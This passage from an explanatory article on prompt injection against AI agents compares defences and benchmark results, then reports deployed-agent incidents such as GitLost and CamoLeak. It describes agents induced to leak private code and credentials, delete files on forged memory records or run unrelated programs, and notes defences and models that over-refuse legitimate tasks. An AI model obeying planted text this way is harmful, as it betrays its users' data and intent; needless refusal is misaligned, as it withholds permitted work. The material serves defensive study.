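| AlignmentCheck | has a model judge whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | plans first, then carries out the plan | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | makes the names of genuine fields hard to guess | 28.7% |
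| CaMeL without policies | keeps untrusted text away from the planning model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | applies rules to tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | also tracks the conditions that led to a value | 0% |

CaMeL's normal mode should have blocked more attacks. Choi and colleagues attribute its failures to a bug they found and reported, in which the code dropped its record of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted that value from a tool result. Strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Progent completed 81.4%. It blocked attacks when its policy restricted the affected argument, but about one attack in five affected something the policy left open.

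When a pin names a source, what matters most is how the system reads the source's name. ROPE takes the sender from the email platform's own record, and SPILLWAY reads fields before they become text for the model. If a stranger's email misleads the model into thinking Anna wrote part of it, both programs still record the stranger as the sender. The model might propose the wrong account, but the check should refuse it. This is an inference from the designs, because Choi and colleagues didn't test either system.

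A pin is much weaker if a language model decides where a value came from, as one does in PACT in some uncertain cases. It is also weak if the software searches a tool's whole output for the value, since the attacker's text is part of that output. ToolFence's derived arguments name a particular field as well as a tool, which should help if the software reads that field directly.

None of this would have prevented the merge. The agent merged the code change that the user had asked it to review and merge. Its only mistake was believing that it had read the code, so a rule restricting the change's number or submitter would still have allowed the merge.

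### Permitted calls that do harm together

The merge was wrong because of a step that hadn't happened. Other attacks add steps, or spread their influence over so many that none looks suspicious. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, collected 644 cases of such *long-horizon* attacks in 28 simulated environments. Three of their five attack types use planted text:

- **Task injection** leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through intermediate steps that seem reasonable.
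- **Objective drifting** gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, product descriptions might persuade a shopping agent to care about a brand when the user had asked for a low price.
- **Memory poisoning** gets the agent to store false information, such as an invented user preference, that affects a later task.

The other two types assume that the user is malicious, so they aren't prompt injection in the sense used here. Jiang and colleagues compared task injection with a single planted message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. These are the attack success rates:

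| Model | Single message | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

A model that resists a single message may still be vulnerable to slower attacks. The single message almost never worked on GPT-5.1, but objective drifting usually did. Task injection never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but memory poisoning worked more than a third of the time.

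How well a defence works also depends on the type of attack. A classifier trained to spot planted instructions cut the success rate of task injection against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%, but it only halved the rate for memory poisoning, from 63.3% to 31.6%. With Gemini 3 Flash, memory poisoning still succeeded 55.1% of the time. The stored information may not resemble an instruction, and it is already in the agent's own memory by the time it does harm.

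Pins don't prevent objective drifting either. If the shopping agent may buy anything in an approved shop, the expensive product still has a valid identifier from the right source. Task injection is easier to restrict because the attacker's task usually needs a call that the user's task doesn't.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on part of AgentLAB, on ASB and on MCPTox, a set of attacks that hide instructions in the descriptions of tools. MCPTox takes its name from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to agents. With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate of the twelve setups in each test:

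| Benchmark | No defence | ToolFence | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.2% (CaMeL) |
| ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 10.4% (CaMeL) |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 10.1% (a filter that removes irrelevant tools) |

The way ToolFence plans explains the MCPTox result. It makes its plan from the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions, so a hostile description can mislead the agent but can't create a permission. Similarly, if an approval from one task turns up in another through memory, ToolFence treats it as data that doesn't authorise anything.

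AgentLAB is harder. Li and colleagues found that planted records could make a false option look like the natural next step. Text spread over several records could also make a harmful action look necessary, and the judge that grants missing permissions would then grant one that was too broad. Removing the judge would prevent this attack, but on ASB the agent completed fewer tasks without the judge than with no defence at all.

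The 29.4% is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say they used all five AgentLAB attack types, two of which come from a malicious user in the original benchmark. ToolFence takes the user's request as its source of authority, so it may have had no basis for refusing some of these attacks. On the other hand, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to ToolFence might do better.

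ToolFence's stage and budget checks add something that a verdict on a single set of arguments lacks, because they depend on what the agent has already done. In the experiment with 285 unauthorised proposals, these shares got through as Li and colleagues added each check:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo's bank | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| and the source of each value | 84.52% | 79.60% |
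| and the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| and the number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% |

No version refused a legitimate proposal. The last two drops are large partly because Li and colleagues had added the kinds of proposals those checks catch.

A budget counts the uses of one permission, so it can miss harm that comes from using two permissions once each. If a task allows the agent to read private notes and later send a message, the agent can make both calls at the right stage and within budget but still reveal the notes in the message. Preventing that requires a record of what the agent has read and who may know it, as in FIDES or APPA.

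### Whether to make the call at all

A budget sets how many times an agent may act, but the agent still chooses whether to act within that limit. Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) requires separate permission for this choice. Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads a log that an outsider could have influenced. CXI asks three questions before the agent changes anything:

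| Authority | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field | May this source set this argument? | The log may supply the path of the failing file once a validator has checked it, but it can't set the field that records a manager's approval. |
| Effect | Has a trusted check accepted what the call will do? | A patch to the right file could still switch off the tests. |
| Invocation | May this call happen now, or happen again? | A line in the log can't authorise a second attempt. |

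Effect authority covers part of what other systems leave unrestricted. A patch is text, like the body of an email, but the computer acts on it. CXI computes exactly how the patch would change a particular version of the repository, and a validator has to accept that change. Applying the same patch to another version requires a new decision.

The system controls invocation authority by issuing a single-use permission tied to the task, the action, its place in the sequence and the number of retries. It records the permission as used in a ledger before the call runs, so two calls cannot share it.

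The three approvals must refer to the same *manifest*, a fixed record of the proposed action and the conditions under which the system checked it. For a manifest *m*, the rule is

Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

so the system can admit the call only if all three hold. If the action changes after the check, the record no longer matches and the call fails. An attacker therefore can't get approval for a harmless patch and then swap in another.

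Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding episodes. In 231 of them, the agent completed the task safely. The other 169 divide as follows:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The software couldn't parse the agent's output | 73 |
| The proposed change had no authorisation for its effect | 61 |
| The authorised change ran but didn't complete the task | 35 |

Santos-Grueiro observed no *escapes*, meaning calls that ran without field, effect or invocation authority. This is good evidence that the program enforced its rules in these episodes, but weaker evidence that the rules were right, because a harmful patch wouldn't count as an escape if a validator had mistakenly accepted it. He doesn't claim that the validators are complete. The 61 refusals are also hard to judge, since some may have been useful changes that the validators didn't cover.

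Another of his experiments shows that the agent's decision to act does need checking. Four open-weight models wrote 240 actions without having to choose from a list. They proposed 45 unauthorised argument values, and in 16 actions, or one in fifteen, the call itself was unauthorised. None of these ran.

Santos-Grueiro also compared the complete system, CXI, with simplified versions on 20 attacks. CXI stopped all 20. A version that approximated PACT by checking arguments according to their roles stopped 12, field checks without a ledger of calls stopped 10, and a ledger without field checks stopped 8. CXI and the PACT approximation both allowed all six legitimate actions. In a separate test with six unsafe actions, the argument-only version let through one harmful patch and one unauthorised retry. These tests are small and cover failures that CXI was designed to prevent, so they show that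 the three authorities catch different problems but not how common each problem is.

Writing the rules takes work. Policies for 24 kinds of action had to classify 149 fields, of which 85 were protected, and needed 141 tests for their validators. The first audit of these policies found 18 problems, half of them severe. Some policies treated a payload that could change the system's behaviour as ordinary data, and others let a free-text field accept too much. Developers writing policies for their own tools would probably make similar mistakes.

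CXI's approach could have helped with the forged code review. A developer could allow a merge only if the system itself had recorded the agent fetching the real code. Text in the change's description couldn't create that record. The agent would then have had to read the malicious code before merging it, but it might still have approved it. No permission system can ensure that the review is competent, or that a comment planted in the code doesn't influence it. Such an approval would be a failure of judgment integrity in a task where the user had asked the agent to use its judgment.

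## Experiments on whether models can tell instructions from data

Most of the defences so far assume that planted text may mislead the model, and they limit what the agent can do afterwards. Developers also try to make the model resist planted text. This could help where a permission check can't, such as when an agent reviews code or writes a report. But the model then needs a rule for handling instructions in outside text, and it would be wrong to ignore all of them.

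### Instructions that the agent should follow

Li and colleagues, who designed ToolFence, describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails the user a one-time verification code and tells the agent to fetch the code and enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that ignored this instruction could not log in. If ToolFence's initial plan left out the mailbox, its judge can grant the agent access. The instruction is safe to follow only if the code goes back to the site the user named, and the instruction's wording can't show whether it will.

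*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark on which ROPE blocked many ordinary tasks, tests this situation directly. Every task includes at least one helpful outside instruction that the agent has to read to finish. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. By Li, Wen and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can do well there by ignoring every outside instruction.

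These are some of their results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | What it does | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.33% | 37.80% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.33% | 31.17% |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | 55.00% | 27.61% |
| PromptGuard2 | looks for planted instructions | 60.00% | 27.15% |
| PIGuard | looks for planted instructions | 10.00% | 1.67% |
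| ProtectAI | looks for planted instructions | 0.00% | 0.85% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI stop nearly every attack, but they also flag helpful instructions as attacks, so the agent rarely finishes a task. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the information the task needs. Task completion under attack was 20.80% with PromptGuard2 and 55.52% with no defence.

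For AgentDyn, Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to complete tasks without asking for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask before steps such as requesting a verification code. In real use, stopping to ask might be right. Li, Wen and colleagues also used a well-known attack template that newer models have probably seen in training, and they say their attacks are weak against the latest models. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about lost utility than about security.

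*AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on generating tests for defences, sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by what the user leaves open. The user leaves open which action to take in 12 tasks and the value of an argument in another 30, and fully specifies the remaining 18. The agent therefore has to rely on outside text in 42 tasks, and argument substitution can exploit that reliance in the 30 where the text supplies an argument's value.

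Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey using their own benchmark, AgentPI, which has five kinds of task that depend on outside text. They tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Many had looked effective on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed outside text that those benchmarks didn't require.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, distinguish three goals that a defence could have:

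- **Disregard** planted content when carrying out the user's task.
- **Process** instruction-like text as data without obeying it, for example when translating an email that contains a request.
- **Follow** an instruction in outside text only if it is consistent with the user's request.

Logging in with a verification code requires a model to follow some instructions in the content it reads and ignore others. Chen and colleagues train their model to disregard planted content, and they describe reliable selective following as an open problem. They also warn that an instruction can be relevant to the task even if the user didn't authorize it.

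### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting (2024) puts special delimiters around every tool result and leaves the model unchanged. Its effect varies by model. On AgentDyn, attack success with Spotlighting fell from 11.89% to 3.80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 but rose from 11.91% to 14.85% for Llama 3.3 70B.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", followed in 2025 and trains the model to use the marking. The developer gives untrusted data its own message type and fine-tunes the model on examples with planted instructions, so it learns to answer only the trusted request. Well-written software can keep outside text within its message type, but it can't stop that text from imitating a trusted message in ordinary characters.

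Another approach changes how the model represents the text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that learns a separate embedding for each role and adds it to the embeddings of the tokens, so the same word is represented differently in the user's request and in a web page. Since the software assigns the role, an attacker can't change it by choosing different words. But text from the page still influences the model's output, so the model has to learn how to use the role information.

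Models may already have much of the information that such embeddings supply. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open-weight models to identify whether text came from the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or the agent's memory. The classifiers were right 97.5–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers, so the classifiers were relying on the formatting. Further experiments couldn't establish whether the models use this information when calling tools.

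### Training a model to prefer the user's instruction

SecAlign, also from 2025, trains a model on pairs of responses. Meta SecAlign, a later version for agents, builds each pair as follows:

1. Take an ordinary example with a trusted request and some data. This is the clean input, *x*<sub>clean</sub>.
2. Insert an instruction from another example at the beginning or end of the data. This gives the injected input, *x*<sub>inj</sub>.
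3. Use the original model's answer to the clean input as the good response, *y*<sub>w</sub>.
4. Use its answer to the inserted instruction as the bad response, *y*<sub>l</sub>.

Training then minimises

−log *σ*( *β* log [*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>)] − *β* log [*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>)] )

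where *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives response *y* to input *x*, *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The expression gets smaller as the new model favours the good response more strongly than the original did.

Chen and colleagues point out a flaw in this. The formula keeps the new model close to the way the original behaves on injected inputs, and that behaviour is exactly what the training should remove. An ideal model would answer an injected input as if the injection weren't there, and would answer clean inputs as the original does:

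*π*<sub>ideal</sub>(*y* | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) = *π*<sub>ideal</sub>(*y* | *x*<sub>clean</sub>) = *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*<sub>clean</sub>)

Nobody has such a model, but the last term is easy to compute during training. SecPO therefore replaces *x*<sub>inj</sub> with *x*<sub>clean</sub> in the two terms that contain *π*<sub>0</sub>. In practice, this gives more weight to the examples in which the injection influenced the original model most.

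SecPO also trains on harder examples than Meta SecAlign does. Meta SecAlign inserts its instructions with a fixed template, whereas SecPO has another model rewrite each instruction up to 240 times and keeps the version that works best against the model in training. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a small Llama model. Chen and colleagues then reused the examples to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

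Attacks adapted to a defence succeed far more often than fixed ones, as Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026). The results for Qwen3.6-27B show how large the difference can be:

| Test | Original model | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, up to 800 adapted attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
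| Attack success, DTaP, stronger fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Benign utility, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

Meta SecAlign appears to have nearly solved the problem on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but it is hardly better than the original model against adapted attacks. SecPO's 8.8% is 7 of 80 cases, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. SecPO also did not reduce utility on AgentDyn. Every AgentDyn task contains a helpful instruction, so the model presumably still acts on some outside instructions despite its training.

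Both of SecPO's changes contribute to this. On a separate test of adapted attacks, the harder examples alone reduced attack success from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new formula reduced it to 13.3%.

That test uses examples from SEP, a benchmark that Zverev and colleagues introduced in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2025). Each example plants an instruction whose answer should contain a particular "witness" word. If the word appears in the response, the model is presumed to have followed the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that word-matching produced 67 false alarms in 1,024 responses, for example by finding "cat" inside "indicate". They therefore also required all nine judgements by other models to agree, and the results matched their own reading of all 1,024 responses.

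A witness word can show that a model carried out an extra instruction, but not that planted text changed a value in the answer the user wanted, so a good SEP score isn't good evidence that a model resists argument substitution. DTaP comes closer to testing this. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a patient, and the planted text contains an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Across 481 cases in which the planted goal resembled the user's, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time with Meta SecAlign and 12.3% with SecPO.

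Chen and colleagues also examined 147 attacks that still worked against SecPO. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and a project file listed an unrelated program as another requirement. The agent made the repair, then wrote and ran the program. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack. Selective following is hard to teach because these attacks closely resemble legitimate instructions such as the website's request for a verification code.

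SecPO depends on the software correctly labeling untrusted text. It also targets planted instructions, but Chen and colleagues expect future attacks to rely more on misleading information, as the data injections that Choi and colleagues studied already do.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's order of precedence, which puts tool results last, comes from the *instruction hierarchy* that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. It ranks sources instead of dividing them into instructions and data. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, define what the model should do by starting with all possible responses and narrowing them down one role at a time:

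*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if that leaves any responses, and *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise

Here *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the set of responses that the higher-ranking roles allow, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set that satisfies the instructions of role *i*. The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with all higher-ranking ones and ignores it otherwise.

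This rule handles the verification code well, because the site's instruction is compatible with the user's wish to log in. It doesn't protect the electricity or telephone bill payment as well, because a user who asks the agent to pay the bill hasn't said which account should receive the money, so a message that supplies Mallory's account doesn't contradict the request. The hierarchy doesn't rank the message below the bill either, since both are tool results.

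*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that Wallace and colleagues trained models to ignore unrelated requests as well as contradictory ones. This helps when planted text asks for a new task, but it may not help when the text supplies an account number for a payment the user requested, because the number is related to the task.

IH-Challenge is OpenAI's 2026 dataset for training this behaviour. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as to keep a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the response complies. During training, an attacker model writes a conflicting low-priority message, tests it on the current version of the target model and revises it. The target model earns a reward when its response passes the check. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong source,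 not that the task was too hard.

A model can also learn to pass such checks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so some tasks penalise refusals of harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score on sensitive questions fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Training GPT-5-Mini on the dataset raised its score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success:

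| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52.4 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a model checking each response | 43.1 | 7.1% |

This is good evidence that training helps, because the attackers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded less often. But they attacked it on IH-Challenge's own tasks, such as getting it to reveal a secret, and not as an agent with tools. The perfect score on the internal test is also limited evidence, because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

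### How the results depend on the set-up

Leong's main experiments tested how models decide for themselves which instruction has authority. The agent manages files and can call a tool to delete them. A record in its memory says to keep the files in a certain directory, while a forged record falsely claims authority to delete files. Leong tested each of 50 versions of the forged record ten times on each of 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The tool was simulated and didn't delete anything.

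The average success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Average across models |
|---|---|
| The call names the protected directory itself | 1.21% |
| The call would delete the protected directory, for example by deleting the folder that contains it | 12.9% |
| The agent calls the delete tool for any directory | 20.2% |

Leong chose the strictest definition before collecting the data and the middle one afterwards, which is normally a reason to prefer the strictest. But deleting a folder usually deletes everything in it, so 12.9% seems closer to the harm a real user would suffer.

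The system prompt also affects whether an attack works. One fixed attack worked on OpenAI's o4-mini in 96% of trials when the system prompt didn't forbid deletion, and in 40.5% when the prompt told the agent it had read-only access. None of the newly worded attacks in that experiment worked on o4-mini under either prompt, so testing a single wording can give a very misleading impression of a model.

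Rearranging the conversation had opposite effects on two models. When it ended with a user's message instead of a tool result, attack success rose from 19.2% to 54.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but fell from 28.8% to 5.2% with GPT-4.1-mini. The two arrangements also differed in other ways, so the order of the messages may not be the only cause. Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted every attack in both arrangements, but in one of them it also failed to carry out any of 50 deletions that the user had authorised, so its resistance there is weak evidence that it can tell instructions from data.

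Asking the model to check the record before acting can help, but the effect depends on the wording. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with one wording, and in all 150 with another that ended by telling it to go on and respond to the user.

The forged claim of authority may not be why the models comply. In one experiment, all ten models followed a colleague's casual request that gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority. They complied in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, depending on the model, and six complied more often than they did with the forged record. The system prompt didn't prohibit deletion, so complying wasn't necessarily a violation, but the result suggests that the models readily act on whatever they find in memory.

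The August 2026 version of Leong's paper reported a high score for models "detecting" the forgery before obeying it. The October 2026 revision withdraws that interpretation because the score came from a keyword search that mostly matched sentences saying there was no sign of fabrication. Leong then ran a new experiment and kept the full responses. In 509 cases, models deleted files even after being asked to reflect, and they expressed doubt in only 25 of those cases. Leong hasn't released the code or data, so other researchers can't yet check the corrected figures.

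Leong also tested a program outside the model that accepts only signed records and limits which files a call can delete. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records, and no call removed a file outside its permitted area. But a party with a valid permission still caused deletions inside that area in 31 of 42 trials. Like an argument pin, the program enforces a limit but has no way to check whether an action within the limit is wanted.

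### Claims that might be true

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The sentence about the approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and the agent needs to know whether it's true. An agent that ignores such claims will also ignore real approvals.

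They tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, it merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. Sometimes the user had asked only for a summary, in which case the assistant shouldn't have replied to either email. These are the shares of cases in which it replied anyway:

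| Model | Ordinary email | Email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The claim of authority made only a small difference. The larger problem was that neither model stayed within the limits of the user's request, and the model trained against prompt injection did worse. The system prompt allowed the assistant to act on requests that matched verifiable company policy, which may have given both models too much room for interpretation. Still, the result suggests that training against planted commands doesn't teach a model what its user has authorised.

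Training a model to resist prompt injection may also make it worse at reporting attacks. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama and Meta SecAlign for summaries with warnings about suspicious content, neither model obeyed any of the planted instructions, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and Meta SecAlign only 54.6%.

From cases like the refund, they construct an informal argument that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests:

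1. For any action that the agent should sometimes take, there is some fact that makes it appropriate, such as the approval.
2. An attacker can assert that fact when it is false.
3. If the agent can't check the fact, the true and false cases look the same to it.
4. A policy that accepts the claim therefore allows the attack, and a policy that rejects it blocks the legitimate request.

ROPE and ToolFence have the same difficulty with an altered account number in a genuine bill. The argument depends heavily on the third step. If the agent can look up the approval in a record that the sender can't edit, the two cases no longer look the same. The argument is therefore a strong reason to give agents ways of checking claims, but it doesn't rule out a secure agent for tasks where the agent can check every important claim.

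### Figures from AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompt-injection results in their *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in an August 2026 update OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two related models, Terra and Luna. These are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own tests, so they aren't the probability that an attacker will break into a real product.

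Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a low success rate for a single attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. As VentureBeat reported, none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attack success was 17.8% for a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, it was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

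Later models have improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result up to then on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, though Anthropic describes the model's overall resistance to attacks in agentic settings as similar to its predecessors'. These models have since been replaced, so the results are better evidence of a trend than of current performance.

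A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks without an attack, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and that unnecessary refusals explained much of the difference. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of similar tasks the model completes when it isn't under attack.

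### Whether training can be enough

The case for training is stronger than it was a year ago. Chen and colleagues say their results weaken the claim that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure". Successful attacks became rarer, and their average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90, although so few succeeded that the second figure is rough. They also mention recent posts that report substantial progress in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

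Yet Chen and colleagues don't think anyone has solved prompt injection, and they expect stronger attacks to defeat their model eventually. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts there will be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Leong concludes that any limit that must hold whatever the model does has to be enforced outside the model.

These positions are compatible, because training reduces how often an attack works, while an enforced boundary makes certain calls impossible as long as the boundary is sound. A 3% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries, but not for one that reads messages from strangers all day and can empty a bank account. Boundaries can fail too, and Chen and colleagues cite several recent escapes from sandboxes, the restricted environments in which agents run code. For the payment to Mallory, a boundary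 is the better protection if the application has a trusted record of BillPay's account. If the only evidence is in text that a stranger could have written, the agent has to use its judgement, and better training is one of the few ways to improve it.

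## Reports from deployed agents

Experiments with simulated tools don't show whether the same failures occur in products that people use. A single working demonstration can show that a failure occurs in a given product, but not how often, because researchers choose which products to examine, usually publish only the attacks that work, and often run them on their own accounts.

Vulnerability records don't supply a rate either. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that coding agents leaked credentials and that the CVE catalogue, the standard list of known software flaws, had no entry yet for this kind of failure.

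### Private code in comments and images

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories. Its Agentic Workflows feature starts an AI agent when something happens in a repository, such as when a team assigns someone an *issue* (a post that reports a bug or requests a change). *GitLost*, Levi's July 2026 post for the security company Noma, describes a workflow in a public repository. Its agent could read issues, post comments and read the organisation's other repositories. Anyone could open an issue there, and one that looked like a colleague's request led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment.

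The agent leaked the secret through the comment's body, which is normally a free argument. Pinning the comment's destination wouldn't have helped, because the agent replied to the right issue. Pinning the repository the agent could read would have prevented the leak, much as GitLab's binding confines an agent to one project. That pin wouldn't interfere with a workflow that needs only the public repository, but it would break one that has to compare several. A more flexible remedy is to let the agent read private files but keep anything derived from them out of public comments, as FIDES can with its lists of permitted readers.

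Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, so no outside organisation lost data. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's broad permissions and to a guardrail that blocked the planted request in one wording but let it through in another. Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and suggested adding a warning to the documentation. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub hadn't added the warning when the article was written and didn't respond to questions from The Register.

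The feature already had safeguards when GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June, including read-only permissions by default, a sandbox behind a firewall, and validation of the agent's outputs. But a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if its job includes replying in public. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma advises giving agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they can disclose publicly. GitHub has since made the feature generally available. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the default protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a developer grants directly, so much of the protection still depends on how developers configure each workflow.

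Claude Code Security Review, which examines proposed code changes, had a similar problem. VPNCentral reports that text in the title of a proposed change could lead the agent to reveal an Anthropic API key and a GitHub access token in a comment on that change. Pinning the comment's destination wouldn't have stopped this either. Keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have prevented the leak.

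GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code, could leak data through images in its replies. A browser displays an image by requesting it from an address, and the request can carry information to anyone able to observe it. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, the flaw could expose source code and access keys from private repositories. The security researcher Omer Mayraz reported it to GitHub, which fixed it in August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat. He published the details in October under the name CamoLeak.

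An image address decides where a request goes, so it acts as an authority-bearing argument even though it appears in a reply. Pinning it might not have been enough here, because Mayraz's attack got past GitHub's existing content security protections, and Dongol's analysis of permitted calls suggests that even a choice among approved addresses can reveal a secret. Turning off images closed this route completely, but users lost a feature.

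CamoLeak also shows why it is hard to count attacks from published reports. VPNCentral's headline describes hackers exploiting the flaw, but the article describes a researcher discovering it. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry titled *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). In that entry, the explanation attached to one news article refers to "potential harm" and the explanation attached to another refers to "realized harm". Adding up such entries would mix demonstrations with thefts.

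### A task the user didn't start

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days in July. The first case involves Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's email, documents and calendar. The security company Manifold found that another extension could start one of Claude's nine built-in tasks by faking a mouse click.

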